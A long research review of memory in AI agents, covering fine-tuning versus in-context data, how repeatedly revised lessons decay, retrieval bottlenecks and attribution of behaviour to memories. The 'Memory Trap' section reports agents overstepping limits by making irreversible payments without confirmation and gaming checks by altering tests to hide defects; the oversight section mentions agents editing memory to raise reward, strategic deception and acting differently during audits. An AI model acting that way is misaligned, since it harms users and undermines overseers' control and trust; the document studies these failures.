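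One test gave descriptions of fictional celebrities and asked which of four names matched each description. Plain fine-tuning scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model always chose names that had been prediction targets in training. The untuned model was nearly perfect with the entire dataset in its prompt, and fine-tuning on the augmented data did about as well. In many of the other tests, augmented fine-tuning beat putting the dataset in the prompt.

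After plain fine-tuning, the model did better than chance on reversed facts that belonged to a larger body of related facts, presumably because the other facts pointed to the same answer. Both methods had difficulty with questions about a category when the data gave only its parent category, and having the data in the prompt barely helped.

Lampinen and colleagues accept that augmentation can solve the problem and avoids the search at test time. But they argue that someone has to estimate in advance which later tasks will matter, whereas with a stored episode that decision can wait until the task arrives. Their argument holds for the colleague's question, which nobody would have thought to add to a training set about test flags. It is weaker for common patterns such as reversals, because a trainer can ask for every fact to be reversed without knowing which reversals anyone will need. For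 inferences that combine facts, the amount of data to generate becomes the obstacle, since 1,000 facts already form 499,500 pairs.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested whether augmentation teaches a model anything beyond the added facts. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on two separate sets of documents about invented categories and augmented only one set. On the other set, the model did no better than a model fine-tuned without augmentation, so it had learned extra facts but no general ability to draw conclusions from what it knew.

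Training the model to think before answering did carry over to new questions. The researchers first trained it on a few worked examples, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. On questions that required combining two facts, this model did about as well as one with all the documents in its prompt. It did comparably well on the set of documents not used in the thinking training.

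A model that thinks before answering can recall a fact from its weights, write it into its context, and reason about it there. This supports the view that models use information more flexibly in context than in weights, but it changes the argument for an external store, because the information can sometimes come from the model's weights. This works only if the model recalls the fact, which it often failed to do in O'Neill's experiments.

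On strict reversals, where no chain of other facts leads to the answer, the trained model performed well below the same model with the data in its prompt. When asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, the trained model went through the celebrities it could remember and recalled what each was known for until one matched, without ever reversing a fact. Checking candidates one by one is feasible with 120 names, especially as the researchers had trained the model to produce names from the list at random. It would work poorly for finding one customer among a million, and the model often made mistakes even when checking a single candidate.

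### Changing what the model has to predict

Trainers can also change the training objective without changing the facts. In masked training, the model fills in blanks using the words on both sides of each one. A variant for ordinary language models shows the model a sentence with a part blanked out, then has it predict the complete sentence. If the blank hides "Plato", the model has to predict "Plato" with "taught Aristotle" already in its context, which supplies the term missing from the ordinary loss.

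*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared both methods with ordinary training, which scored near 0% on reversals. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Data | Masked training | Blanked sentence, then complete sentence | Either method, if the first name is never blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple invented relations | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
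| Fictional celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The last column shows that neither method teaches the model to reverse relations in general. A reversal works only if training has made the model predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. The middle two columns don't show which method is better, because the last two rows use a different pretrained model for each method.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that a fact and its reverse produced quite different patterns inside the networks, and a test with a simple linear classifier revealed no consistent step from one to the other. They conclude that the network probably stores the two directions as separate entries, though a more complicated link could exist. Their conclusion may not hold for every design. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes a mechanism that keeps evidence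 learned from the forward statement usable when the positions are swapped.

### Eight methods under four kinds of change

The experiments above mostly test single facts put to a new use. Weight updates have better prospects when many examples share a pattern, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) includes tests of that sort. It compares eight ways of adapting a model as tasks arrive in stages. To measure what carries forward, it takes each stage $k$ after the first and computes the gain

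$$A_{k-1}(k) - A_0(k)$$

where $A_i(k)$ is the accuracy on stage $k$ of a model trained only up to stage $i$, and $A_0$ refers to the original model. It then averages these gains. If the original model scores 40% on the second stage, and training on the first stage alone raises this to 46%, the gain for the second stage is 6 points.

Two of the methods do not change the weights. GEPA rewrites the system prompt and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE edits a playbook of written lessons. Four methods update all the weights in most of the tests. SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. SDFT also pulls the model towards its own predictions from the previous stage. GRPO works as described earlier, and SDPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, unlike the SDPO that PMD extends. The other two compress context. Cartridges trains a small block of KV cache to replace a body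 of text, and In-place TTT makes temporary weight changes as it reads each input.

| What changes | Test | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Tool use, then financial questions, then biology | SDFT, the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three |
| Individual facts | Wikipedia facts that changed between monthly snapshots | GEPA on the changed facts; GRPO for learning changes without losing stable facts |
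| A slow, noisy trend | Whether a share rises in the 30 days after a company's annual report | SDFT on later years; Cartridges was the most stable |
| The state an agent leaves behind | Chains of up to ten steps in a simulated Gmail | Undecided, because only ACE and SFT took part, with different models |

Weight updates clearly worked better when the task changed. GEPA's score on the financial questions rose by almost 40% during the financial stage, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. SDFT, which updates the weights, improved more gradually and kept its gains.

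The results on changing facts depend heavily on the scoring method. In the main test, GEPA's score on changed facts reached 0.24 at the last stage, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GEPA chose its prompts by their scores on a validation set of changed facts, which may make its results look better than they are. SDFT seemed to damage stable facts most, lowering the score on them from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO gained 1.6 points on average and kept the stable facts, but each stage tested only 50 changed facts, so its average gain amounts to less than one fact.

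Many of the "changes" in that test were only edits to formatting or wording. A cleaned version, which also gave partial credit, removed most of the evidence that learning new facts damages old ones. SFT and SDFT neither learned the new facts nor harmed the old ones. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 at the last stage, and SDPO started at 0.17. Some weight updates still had a small advantage on the cleaned test.

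SDFT's success with annual reports is less certain. Its accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, while GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse at predicting them. But by the end, 2020 was the only future year left, with 50 reports in the test. An accuracy of 62% means 31 correct answers, where guessing would give about 25, and the standard error is about 7 percentage points.

The Gmail test gives an agent chains of steps, such as creating a label, renaming it, and applying it to an email. ACE's playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step chains, but the test chains were not held out from those used to produce the playbook. The 8-billion-parameter model completed no three-step chains before training on a stronger agent's successful runs and 40.0% afterward. With either method, the agent failed almost all ten-step chains, and the smaller model completed 6.7%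 of them.

SFT's poor results elsewhere are weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers set SFT's learning rate to a tenth of SDFT's in the first and third tests to keep the model from collapsing, and each stage lasted only about 16 steps. Apart from the Gmail test, all the results come from one 8-billion-parameter model that produced no reasoning before its answers.

None of the eight methods searches a store of past episodes, so the comparison can't show whether weight updates work better than such a store. GEPA and ACE each carry a single text from stage to stage, and new advice in it can displace old advice. A store could keep the prompt from the financial stage and retrieve it for financial questions. This might have prevented much of GEPA's loss, especially because any answer in the wrong format scored zero. A store with dates could keep both versions of a changed fact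 and show which is current. Saved episodes look least promising for the annual reports, because each report contains very little usable signal and a search would return only a few reports.

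## What is lost when stored episodes are summarised

An explicit store records what happened only as long as its contents match the episodes. Most systems have a model condense episodes into lessons, and many have it revise those lessons as new episodes arrive. One round of condensing seemed to help in ReasoningBank, where lessons worked better than raw episodes on web tasks. Repeated revision is riskier, because after the first round the model works partly from its own earlier text.

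### The same episodes on two schedules

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave models the same episodes on different schedules. On the one-pass schedule, a model read all the episodes and wrote the memory in one go. On the streaming schedule, it revised the memory after each new batch, as a working agent would have to. The researchers then put the entire memory in the prompt to rule out retrieval errors.

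Their cleanest test uses puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Each puzzle shows coloured grids before and after some change, and the model has to write a program that makes the same change. Zhang and colleagues generated puzzles by combining one of six rules for selecting objects, such as "the largest object" or "everything inside the frame", with one of seven operations, such as recolouring. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory and had it build a memory from those puzzles and their correct solutions. With the one-pass memory, it still solved nearly all of them. With the streaming memory, it solved only 10 after ten rounds. (The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but in the results 54% is roughly the accuracy.)

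Every episode contained a correct solution, and the model could already solve the puzzles. Bad lessons therefore can't easily be attributed to bad experience, as they could be if an agent had learned from its own failed attempts. Both memories also came from the same episodes and instructions, so the schedule is the likely source of the difference.

The fall from 100% is weaker evidence than the gap between the schedules. A model that solves a puzzle once may fail it on another try, so some drop was likely even without a memory. When the researchers repeated the experiment ten times, the one-pass memory averaged 70.0% and the streaming memory 55.8%. They also tested 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory. Average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds, and 13 of the puzzles went unsolved in all ten runs. A model with an even chance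 of solving a puzzle would fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand, so luck is a poor explanation for these failures.

Part of the loss arises when the model uses the memory. GEPA, a prompt-rewriting method, raised accuracy with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3% through an instruction to treat the memory as a tentative hint.

In another experiment, a memory made of general notes became less useful after repeated revision. GPT-5.4 wrote ten notes about ALFWorld's household tasks in one pass. A much weaker model, GPT-5-nano, then revised them 200 times, reading six more episodes each time. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 41 of 48 test tasks with the original notes, 22 with the final notes and 19 without any memory. Of the 38 final notes, 21 contained the same advice about keeping a desk lamp on, which matters in only 8 of the 48 tasks, and two notes were identical.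 An earlier note saying that cooling an object takes fewer steps than heating it had disappeared.

The weak reviser may explain much of this decay, but stronger models also declined. Zhang and colleagues let four recent models manage their own memory files over 400 steps and tested each on 50 puzzles. All four improved at first and then got worse, and only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its score without memory. The size of the declines is uncertain because each score has a standard error of up to about 7 points, and measuring from the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates the fall.

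### How a lesson goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues describe three ways that summarising episodes can go wrong: grouping the wrong episodes, dropping the conditions under which a lesson applies, and fitting the lesson too closely to a few examples.

Suppose the coding agent encounters a database-lock error in two repositories. In one, parallel tests compete for the same database, and the `--serial` flag helps. In the other, a crashed process still holds the lock, and someone has to stop that process. The two episodes look alike, and a model that summarises them together may write "For lock errors, run the tests serially", which is wrong for the second repository.

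This happened in the puzzle experiments. After ten passes over the 19 puzzles, one memory contained a single entry, an instruction to treat the largest object as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. GPT-5.4 then attempted a puzzle that also contained a large frame and smaller objects, but the correct rule was to erase everything of the frame's colour and keep the rest. Its program passed all ten test grids without the memory, but with the memory it followed the frame procedure, erased everything and passed none.

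GPT-5.4 could tell the puzzle types apart. It eventually saved examples of all six types when it could choose to keep whole puzzles, although this took 568 examples. But when it had to condense eight new puzzles at every step, it regularly merged different types.

Even a correctly grouped lesson can lose the conditions that make it useful. In one run, GPT-5-mini took a lesson about recolouring the largest object and rewrote it 50 times. The first version mentioned "max size". The last one referred to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", which doesn't tell a solver what to measure. In ALFWorld, lessons from tasks that only involved moving an object interfered with tasks where the agent had to clean the object first.

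The third mechanism appears when the episodes are too similar. After repeatedly condensing puzzles of one type, the agent still solved those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations of them.

Revising a stored entry can erase evidence of earlier episodes. One entry began as a rule for keeping objects inside a frame, with a note that some puzzles also mirrored those objects. A later version mentioned recolouring instead of mirroring. The final version replaced this with a note that the objects might all move by the same distance. Someone reading only the final version couldn't tell that the mirrored and recoloured puzzles had occurred. Zhang and colleagues could trace the changes because their software had saved a copy of the memory at every step.

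### Limiting what each update can change

To find which part of the process caused the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or do at each update. The table shows accuracy in per cent after 400 updates, with one puzzle per update.

| Memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.6 |
| Lessons the model can rewrite | 43.2 |
| Lessons it can only add to, with earlier ones visible | 50.0 |
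| Lessons it can add or delete but not edit | 64.0 |
| Lessons it can only add to, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Original puzzles and solutions | 76.6 |

The table only weakly supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Preventing rewriting alone added 6.8 points, which is no more than the standard deviation of the rewritten memory's score. Hiding the earlier lessons from the model added another 20 points, so reading its own flawed text seems to have lowered the score more than editing it did. But hiding the lessons no longer helped with eight puzzles per update. It also prevented the model from detecting duplicates, and the store eventually outgrew the context window.

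Accuracy was highest with the original puzzles and didn't decline as more arrived. The evidence from other benchmarks is less direct, because the paper's "raw trajectories" are mostly model-written summaries of single episodes. In ALFWorld, three models had success rates of 81% to 92% with the full set of these summaries, and 48% to 85% with lessons merged across episodes. On AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps, the best merged lessons did better for two of four models. Like ReasoningBank's results, these suggest that condensing an episode once is fairly safe and that much of the damage comes from merging and revising.

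### How a system writes and how it searches

In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) combined three ways of writing memories with three ways of searching them to compare the effects of each step. GPT-5-mini answered 1,540 questions about long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark.

The simplest system stored the conversation unchanged in chunks of three turns. The second had a model extract facts and update them when newer facts conflicted. The third had a model summarise each session in a paragraph. Every search returned five items. One search method compared embeddings, another matched keywords using BM25, and the third combined the top ten results from both and had GPT-5.2 choose the best five. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

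| What the system stored | Embedding search | Keyword search | Combined search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that how a system searches its memory affects accuracy far more than how it writes to it. Averaged over the three kinds of store, accuracy ranged from 57.1% with keyword search to 77.2% with combined search, a difference of 20 points. They put the effect of writing at 3 to 8 points, but in their table the gap between the best and worst stores is 7.8 points for two of the search methods and 13.3 points for keyword search.

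The search method appears to matter more than how episodes are written to memory mostly because the comparison includes keyword search, which is weak. Moving from embedding search to combined search added only 3.8 points on average, about half the gap between raw chunks and summaries. The results therefore support avoiding keyword search on its own, but they don't show that how episodes are written matters little once the search is reasonably good.

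The researchers also classified the wrong answers. Most fell under "retrieval failure", which includes cases where the answer was missing from the store because the model had left it out while writing. With combined search, retrieval failures affected 11.4% of questions for raw chunks and 18.2% for summaries. Lost detail may explain some of that difference, but the study didn't measure this separately.

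Summaries did beat raw chunks when retrieval used keyword search. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a summary contains more of the words a question might use. Summaries also cover more of the conversation history, since five summaries describe five whole sessions while five chunks contain only 15 turns.

This study qualifies the one by Zhang and colleagues mainly by adding search failure, which their design excluded by putting the whole memory in the prompt. When a store is too large for that, a poor search can do as much harm as a poor summary. The LoCoMo comparison provides little evidence about repeated revision, because its systems summarised each session only once and changed stored facts only when new ones overlapped with them. LoCoMo also tests recall of what people said, which favours exact records, whereas a test of whether an agent can apply a lesson to a new task might not.

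### A note that covers more than the event

A summary can also record permission that nobody granted. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete some benchmark results and, when the agent asked for confirmation, replied, "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The agent then saved a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". When given that note in a later session, the agent sent a simulated payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten attempts. Without the note, it raised the problem every time.

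*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models and GPT-5.6. Each model first did harmless coding chores in which the user waived confirmation. In a fresh session, it then faced a high-stakes task with no memory, with the transcript of a chore, or with its own note about the chore. The memories came only from coding, but the later tasks were from everyday life, such as cancelling a care visit. The table shows how often, in per cent, the Claude models took an irreversible action without the necessary check.

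| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 34 | 79 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1 | 23 | 58 |
| Sonnet 5 | 11 | 14 | 39 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1 | 17 | 16 |
| Fable 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

GPT-5.6 also acted without checking more often when it had its notes.

Liang and colleagues separate mistakes in writing a memory from mistakes in using it. Let $\operatorname{sc}(H)$ be the situations that the original interaction $H$ really covers, and $\operatorname{sc}(m)$ the situations that the memory $m$ claims to cover. There is a writing error if

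$$\operatorname{sc}(m) \setminus \operatorname{sc}(H) \neq \varnothing$$

which means that the memory claims to cover at least one situation that the interaction doesn't. There is an error in use if the agent acts on the memory in a situation outside $\operatorname{sc}(m)$. In the example, the user's reply covered one deletion, while the note covered any action. An agent that applies the note to a payment is following a badly written memory. An agent that does the same after reading the transcript has made an error in use, because the transcript still shows what the user was talking about.

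A model acting as judge compared 599 notes with the instructions they were based on and rated 93% of the notes as broader than the originals. But raw transcripts also led to unsafe actions, and on tasks where the agent had to apply a batch of decisions, they were as harmful as notes for some models. Narrower wording didn't reliably help. Notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest, so someone checking only the text of a note could miss the danger.

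The difference between notes and transcripts was larger when the memory contained a procedure. The agents first repaired ten tests that were outdated because the code had changed on purpose, so updating the test was the right fix. They then worked on 50 cases in which the test was correct and the code was broken. Sonnet 5 altered the test to hide the defect in 82% of runs with its notes, 1% with the transcripts and 3% without memory. The five Claude models hid a defect that gave unknown users administrator rights in 33 of 60 runs with notes and in none of 15 without memory.

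Notes also affected how Opus 4.7 judged people's work. After users complained about careless feedback, it wrote notes that raised its rate of finding flaws in sound arguments from about 1% to 60%.

These experiments don't show how often such failures happen in real use, because Liang and colleagues designed the later tasks to fall outside what each memory should cover, and the software always loaded the note. In a large store, a search might not retrieve a note about deleting files when the task concerns payments. The results do show that summarising an episode once, with no later revisions, can drop a crucial condition.

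### When to keep the episode and when to condense it

The strongest argument for summarising episodes is that the originals are long. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a prompt with 400 puzzles and their solutions took about 250,000 tokens, and puzzles are short compared with a day of an agent's commands and error messages. Performance fell by only about two points when the number of puzzles tripled, but the system still has to process all the text. For AppWorld, the researchers summarised each episode because the originals were too long to fit together in one prompt.

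Raw episodes are also tied to their setting. A transcript about one repository contains file names and false starts that are useless elsewhere, and an agent has to work out the general point again each time it reads the transcript. A lesson states that point directly and can apply to tasks that look different. The notes about skipping confirmation carried over from coding to everyday life in this way. Such transfer is desirable for a good lesson, but it is dangerous when the note records a permission.

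On the present evidence, a raw episode is better when a later question may depend on a detail, when similar tasks need different rules, or when the memory records what a user allowed. A condensed memory looks better when many episodes concern the same kind of task, the system writes the lesson once, and reading the originals would take too much room. Keeping fewer episodes also saves space. In ALFWorld, 64 single-episode summaries did nearly as well as the full set for two of three models.

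A system can also keep both lessons and episodes, linking each lesson to the episodes behind it. An agent could then read the lesson first and open the episode when the stakes are high or the lesson doesn't quite fit. This takes more storage but adds little reading if the agent seldom opens the originals. Zhang and colleagues found that larger batches help when a system must revise its lessons. GPT-5.4 reached 59.0% when it condensed 32 puzzles at a time and 43.2% when it condensed one at a time. Grouping episodes by task type before condensing them also helped.

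Consolidating information in a model's weights also loses detail, as O'Neill's experiments with successive facts showed. The causes may differ, since alternating between tasks helps protect what a network has learned, while mixing task types in one batch made the written lessons worse. A reader can compare two versions of a written memory and see that advice about desk lamps has displaced advice about cooling, but losses in the weights leave no text to compare.

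## Whether a readable memory explains behaviour

A readable memory does not necessarily explain what an agent did. If the store holds the note about `--serial` and the agent uses the flag, it might have done so even without the note, because the repository's documentation recommends the flag or because the model saw many similar projects in training.

### Records as an aid to oversight

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied and mitigated*, argues that people won't be able to watch everything an agent does once it runs a power grid or gives medical advice, so they will have to consult its memories. DeChant also says that explaining why an agent did something requires an accurate history of what it did. For that purpose, the memories should cover what the agent perceived and how internal states, such as its goals, led to its actions. The only trace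 of internal states in a raw episode is whatever reasoning the model wrote down.

Episodic memories may also be easier to control than other information. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, whereas its own history may exist only in its store, where users can withhold it. DeChant proposes four principles for building such stores:

1. People should be able to interpret the memories, either by reading them or by asking questions about them.
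2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. Users should be able to detach the memories from the rest of the system.
4. The agent should not be able to edit its memories once they exist.

The fourth principle guards against an agent raising its reward by changing its memory, which it could do if the reward depends on a performance figure it reports from memory. Every system in which a model revises its own lessons breaks this principle. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the agent edits a working memory, and the system periodically reconciles it with an immutable ledger of episodes. But an immutable ledger conflicts with the user's right to delete, and DeChant acknowledges some tension between the second and fourth principles.

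Alongside these benefits, DeChant describes several risks. Memory makes it easier for an agent to keep track of what it has done and what it has told people, which it must do to deceive them over a long period. In an experiment DeChant cites, GPT-4 was pressured to break the law in a simulation, and it deceived strategically about three times as often with a scratchpad as without one. A household robot's memories could let one person spy on another. An agent might also learn when safety audits usually happen and behave differently at those times.

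Agents may also reuse memories in ways nobody expects. DeChant imagines a robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour but misses that the owner asked first. Later, the robot walks into the neighbour's flat to get some. In 2025 DeChant conceded that many of these risks had not yet appeared in deployed models.

An agent's choice of what to save might also reveal its priorities, since such choices may be harder to fake than a statement of its values. However, the choice also depends on the agent's instructions. ReasoningBank's instructions call for warnings after a failure, so a store full of warnings mainly shows that the agent failed often.

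### Taking a memory away

The simplest way to find out whether a record influenced an agent is to remove it and run the task again. The effect of a memory $e$ is

$$\Delta(e) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid M] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid M \setminus \{e\}]$$

where $M$ is the full store, $M \setminus \{e\}$ is the store without $e$, and $Y$ is the outcome, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many runs, because a model can act differently each time.

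In a hypothetical example, the coding agent succeeds in 90% of runs with the `--serial` record in its store and in 60% without it. The effect is 30 percentage points, and 50 runs of each kind would be enough to detect it. But to distinguish 65% from 60% with reasonable confidence, an engineer would need about 750 runs of each kind.

An effect of zero is ambiguous, because the software may never have retrieved the record. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, separate the two possibilities by writing the effect for a request $q$ as a product:

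$$U(e \mid q) = P(e \in R \mid q) \cdot U_R(e \mid q)$$

The first factor is the probability that $e$ is among the retrieved records $R$. The second is how much $e$ improves the outcome when it is in the prompt, compared with the record that would otherwise take its place. In the example, the software might always retrieve the record for the request about the currency field and never for "tidy up the invoice code". The removal test would then give 0.30 for the first request and 0 for the second, even if the record would have helped equally with both.

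The software often fails to retrieve the memories that a question requires. It missed 61 of 113 on LongMemEval and two thirds of 359 on LoCoMo.

The effects of deleting records one at a time also don't sum to the effect of deleting them together. If two records contain the same advice about the flag, deleting either one changes nothing, and an engineer who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. When a task needs several records at once, the separate effects sum to too much instead. In Behnam and Wang's LongMemEval runs, the share of correct answers stayed near 0.2 until the prompt contained every required memory, and then jumped to 0.73. If a question needs two memories, removing either one lowers accuracy by about 53 percentage points. Those two losses sum to more than 100 points, although removing both memories would also lower accuracy by only about 53.

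### The same test for weights

For an episode in the training data, the equivalent of deleting a record is to train the model again without that episode:

$$\Delta_w(e) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta(D)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta(D \setminus \{e\})]$$

Here $\theta(D)$ denotes the weights produced by training on the data $D$. Testing a thousand episodes this way takes a thousand extra training runs, and in practice several thousand, because two runs on identical data can differ by chance. In reinforcement learning, an early episode also changes the model and therefore the later rollouts it learns from, so leaving out one episode alters much of the remaining data.

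Training-data attribution tries to estimate the effect without retraining. One family of methods, influence functions, uses the approximation

$$\theta_{-e} - \theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(\theta; e)$$

where $\theta_{-e}$ stands for the weights without the episode, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $H$ is a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.

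Suppose a model has one weight, and training sets it to the average of the data, which are 2, 4 and 9. The weight is 5, and without the 9 it would be 3, a change of −2. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the 9 is $5 - 9 = -4$ and $H$ is 1, so the formula gives $-4/3$, or about −1.3. This has the right sign but is a third too small. With a thousand examples, the estimate would be almost exact.

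The estimate is less reliable for language models than in this example. Their loss does not form a simple bowl, and training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. For a model with billions of weights, $H$ has far too many entries to compute, so every practical method approximates it. Researchers can check an estimate by retraining, but this is usually too expensive for large models. For now, attribution is a reasonable way to find training examples worth examining, but it can't reliably establish that one episode caused one action.

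The memory store is much easier to test than learned weights because an engineer can delete a record and rerun the task within minutes. The test may show that the record had no effect on the system's behaviour.

### Damaging memories on purpose

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran large-scale tests of this kind in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. They tested for what they call experience faithfulness, the degree to which an agent's behaviour changes when someone changes the memory it receives. They removed some memories and damaged others in several ways.

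| Change | Raw episodes | Condensed memories |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | The whole section disappears | The whole section disappears |
| Empty | The heading stays without its contents | The heading stays without its contents |
| Irrelevant | Episodes from unrelated tasks | General remarks, for example about art |
| Shuffle | The same steps in random order | Not used |
| Corrupt | Not used | Error tags in place of some words |
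| Filler | Not used | Strings of symbols |

The experiments used four existing memory systems. ExpeL gathers experience beforehand, then gives the agent both written insights and similar successful episodes. Dynamic Cheatsheet updates a collection of tips and solutions between tasks. ReasoningBank supplies only condensed memories, and G-Memory serves teams of agents that share a store. The 13 models included seven from the Qwen3 family, as well as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though no system ran with all of them. The nine environments were four sets of knowledge questions, two sets of mathematics problems, the simulated household ALFWorld, and the web benchmarks WebArena and WebShop.

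The table gives some of the success rates in per cent.

| System, model and environment | Change to the memory | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B, ALFWorld | Irrelevant episodes in place of curated ones | 78.4 | 47.8 |
| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B, ALFWorld | Agents' own episodes emptied | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B, ALFWorld | Symbols in place of condensed memories | 78.4 | 77.6 |
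| G-Memory, GPT-5.2, ALFWorld | Agents' own episodes shuffled | 75.4 | 47.0 |
| ExpeL, Claude Sonnet 4.6, HotpotQA | Various changes to condensed memories | 53 | 47 to 56 |

Of ALFWorld's 134 tasks, the Qwen agents solved 41 fewer with irrelevant episodes but only one fewer with every lesson replaced by symbols. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents depend on raw episodes and largely disregard condensed memories. Six Qwen3 models with ExpeL, ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, solved more tasks as size increased but still reacted little to damaged insights. Each model had written its own insights, so the larger ones presumably had better text to work with.

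The contrast between raw and condensed memories may be partly due to how severely each was changed. In the paper's example of an irrelevant episode, the question is where somebody's father was born, but the agent searches for two mathematicians and answers "yes". An agent that imitates this will do badly, which shows that it attends to the episode but is little evidence of how much it gains from good ones. The change in the example of a corrupted lesson is much milder. Error tags replace a few words, but the advice to look up a person's exact name is still readable. The result for symbols is harder to explain this way, because they contain no advice.

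### When removal hurts and scrambling doesn't

ReasoningBank is the most informative case because its agent has no raw episodes to use instead of the lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered the success rate in all four parts of WebArena. Corrupting the lessons or replacing them with irrelevant remarks or symbols made little difference, and sometimes the agent did slightly better. The pattern was much the same with Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3 Pro.

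A removal test needs a placebo, meaning text of the same form without the content. Medical trials use placebos because patients who take a pill may improve for reasons other than the drug. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent succeeds in 40% of tasks with no memory section, 47% with a section full of symbols, and 48% with real lessons. The removal test gives an effect of 8 points, but 7 of those come from having the section and only 1 from what it contains.

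Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gain may come from the mere presence of a block of text, or from its style. But on the same benchmark, Ouyang and colleagues found that raw episodes helped much less than lessons. If any text under a heading were enough, the raw episodes should have helped as much as the lessons, unless their length distracted the agent.

Chance could also hide a real effect of the lessons. The four parts of WebArena have between 106 and 187 tasks, so each success rate has a standard error of roughly 4 or 5 points. The whole benefit that Ouyang and colleagues reported for ReasoningBank was 4.6 to 8.3 points. The finding that scrambled lessons worked about as well is based on a pattern across several models and tasks, but the content could still have contributed a few points.

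### Why agents might neglect their lessons

Zhao and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that the lessons are often vague or don't fit the task. They examined web tasks where the agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. For the two Qwen models, 61% to 87% of these failures happened because the lessons drew the agent away from its goal. Gemini's failures were more varied. On map tasks, half happened because the agent jumped to a conclusion suggested by earlier experience.

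In one case, a user asked how much money, including shipping, to expect back for an order cancelled in 2022. One of the agent's lessons advised against opening an order's details if the total was visible. The agent mentioned this advice, didn't open the details, and reported $2,126.32 for the wrong order. Without lessons, it opened the details of the right order and found the correct amount, $365.42.

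This case seems to conflict with the claim that agents disregard condensed memories, since a lesson can't mislead an agent that ignores it. A single pair of runs is weak evidence, because the agent might have picked the wrong order anyway. But if these failures are typical, some lessons do change what agents do, and the harmful ones may cancel out the helpful ones.

The second proposed cause is a bias in how models process a prompt. Zhao and colleagues divided ExpeL's prompts into the system instruction, the condensed memories, the raw episodes and the record of the current task. They used gradients to estimate how strongly each part influenced the output of Qwen3 models. Condensed memories scored low in every layer, raw episodes scored moderately, and the record of the current task dominated the later layers.

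The researchers applied this method only to the prompt before the agent's last action, so it can miss a lesson's earlier influence. A lesson may affect the first step by sending the agent to the right page. By the last step, the record of the current task contains everything that followed from that choice, so the method credits the record instead of the lesson. Gradients also measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, which can differ from the effect of removing a whole passage.

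The third cause is that some tasks don't require experience. A model may already be able to answer knowledge questions, or find the answers, without it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with ExpeL and Qwen3-32B on two more sets of questions that require several facts. The agent answered 62% of the first set correctly with intact memories and 63% to 65% with damaged ones. On the second set, its score fell from 48% to between 43% and 47%. Each set had only 100 questions, so these differences are weak evidence of any effect. Raw episodes made as little difference as lessons on these questions, which fits the explanation.

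### What success rates can't show

Experience faithfulness is defined in terms of behaviour, but most of the evidence consists of success rates, which can stay the same even when behaviour changes a lot. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks with its lessons and 50 with symbols in their place, but only 30 of the tasks are solved both times. The success rate is the same, but the result changed on 40 tasks. The agent may also have taken different steps on the 30 tasks it solved both times.

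A better measure would compare the runs themselves:

$$F(e) = \mathbb{E}[d(\tau_M, \tau_{M \setminus \{e\}})] - \mathbb{E}[d(\tau_M, \tau'_M)]$$

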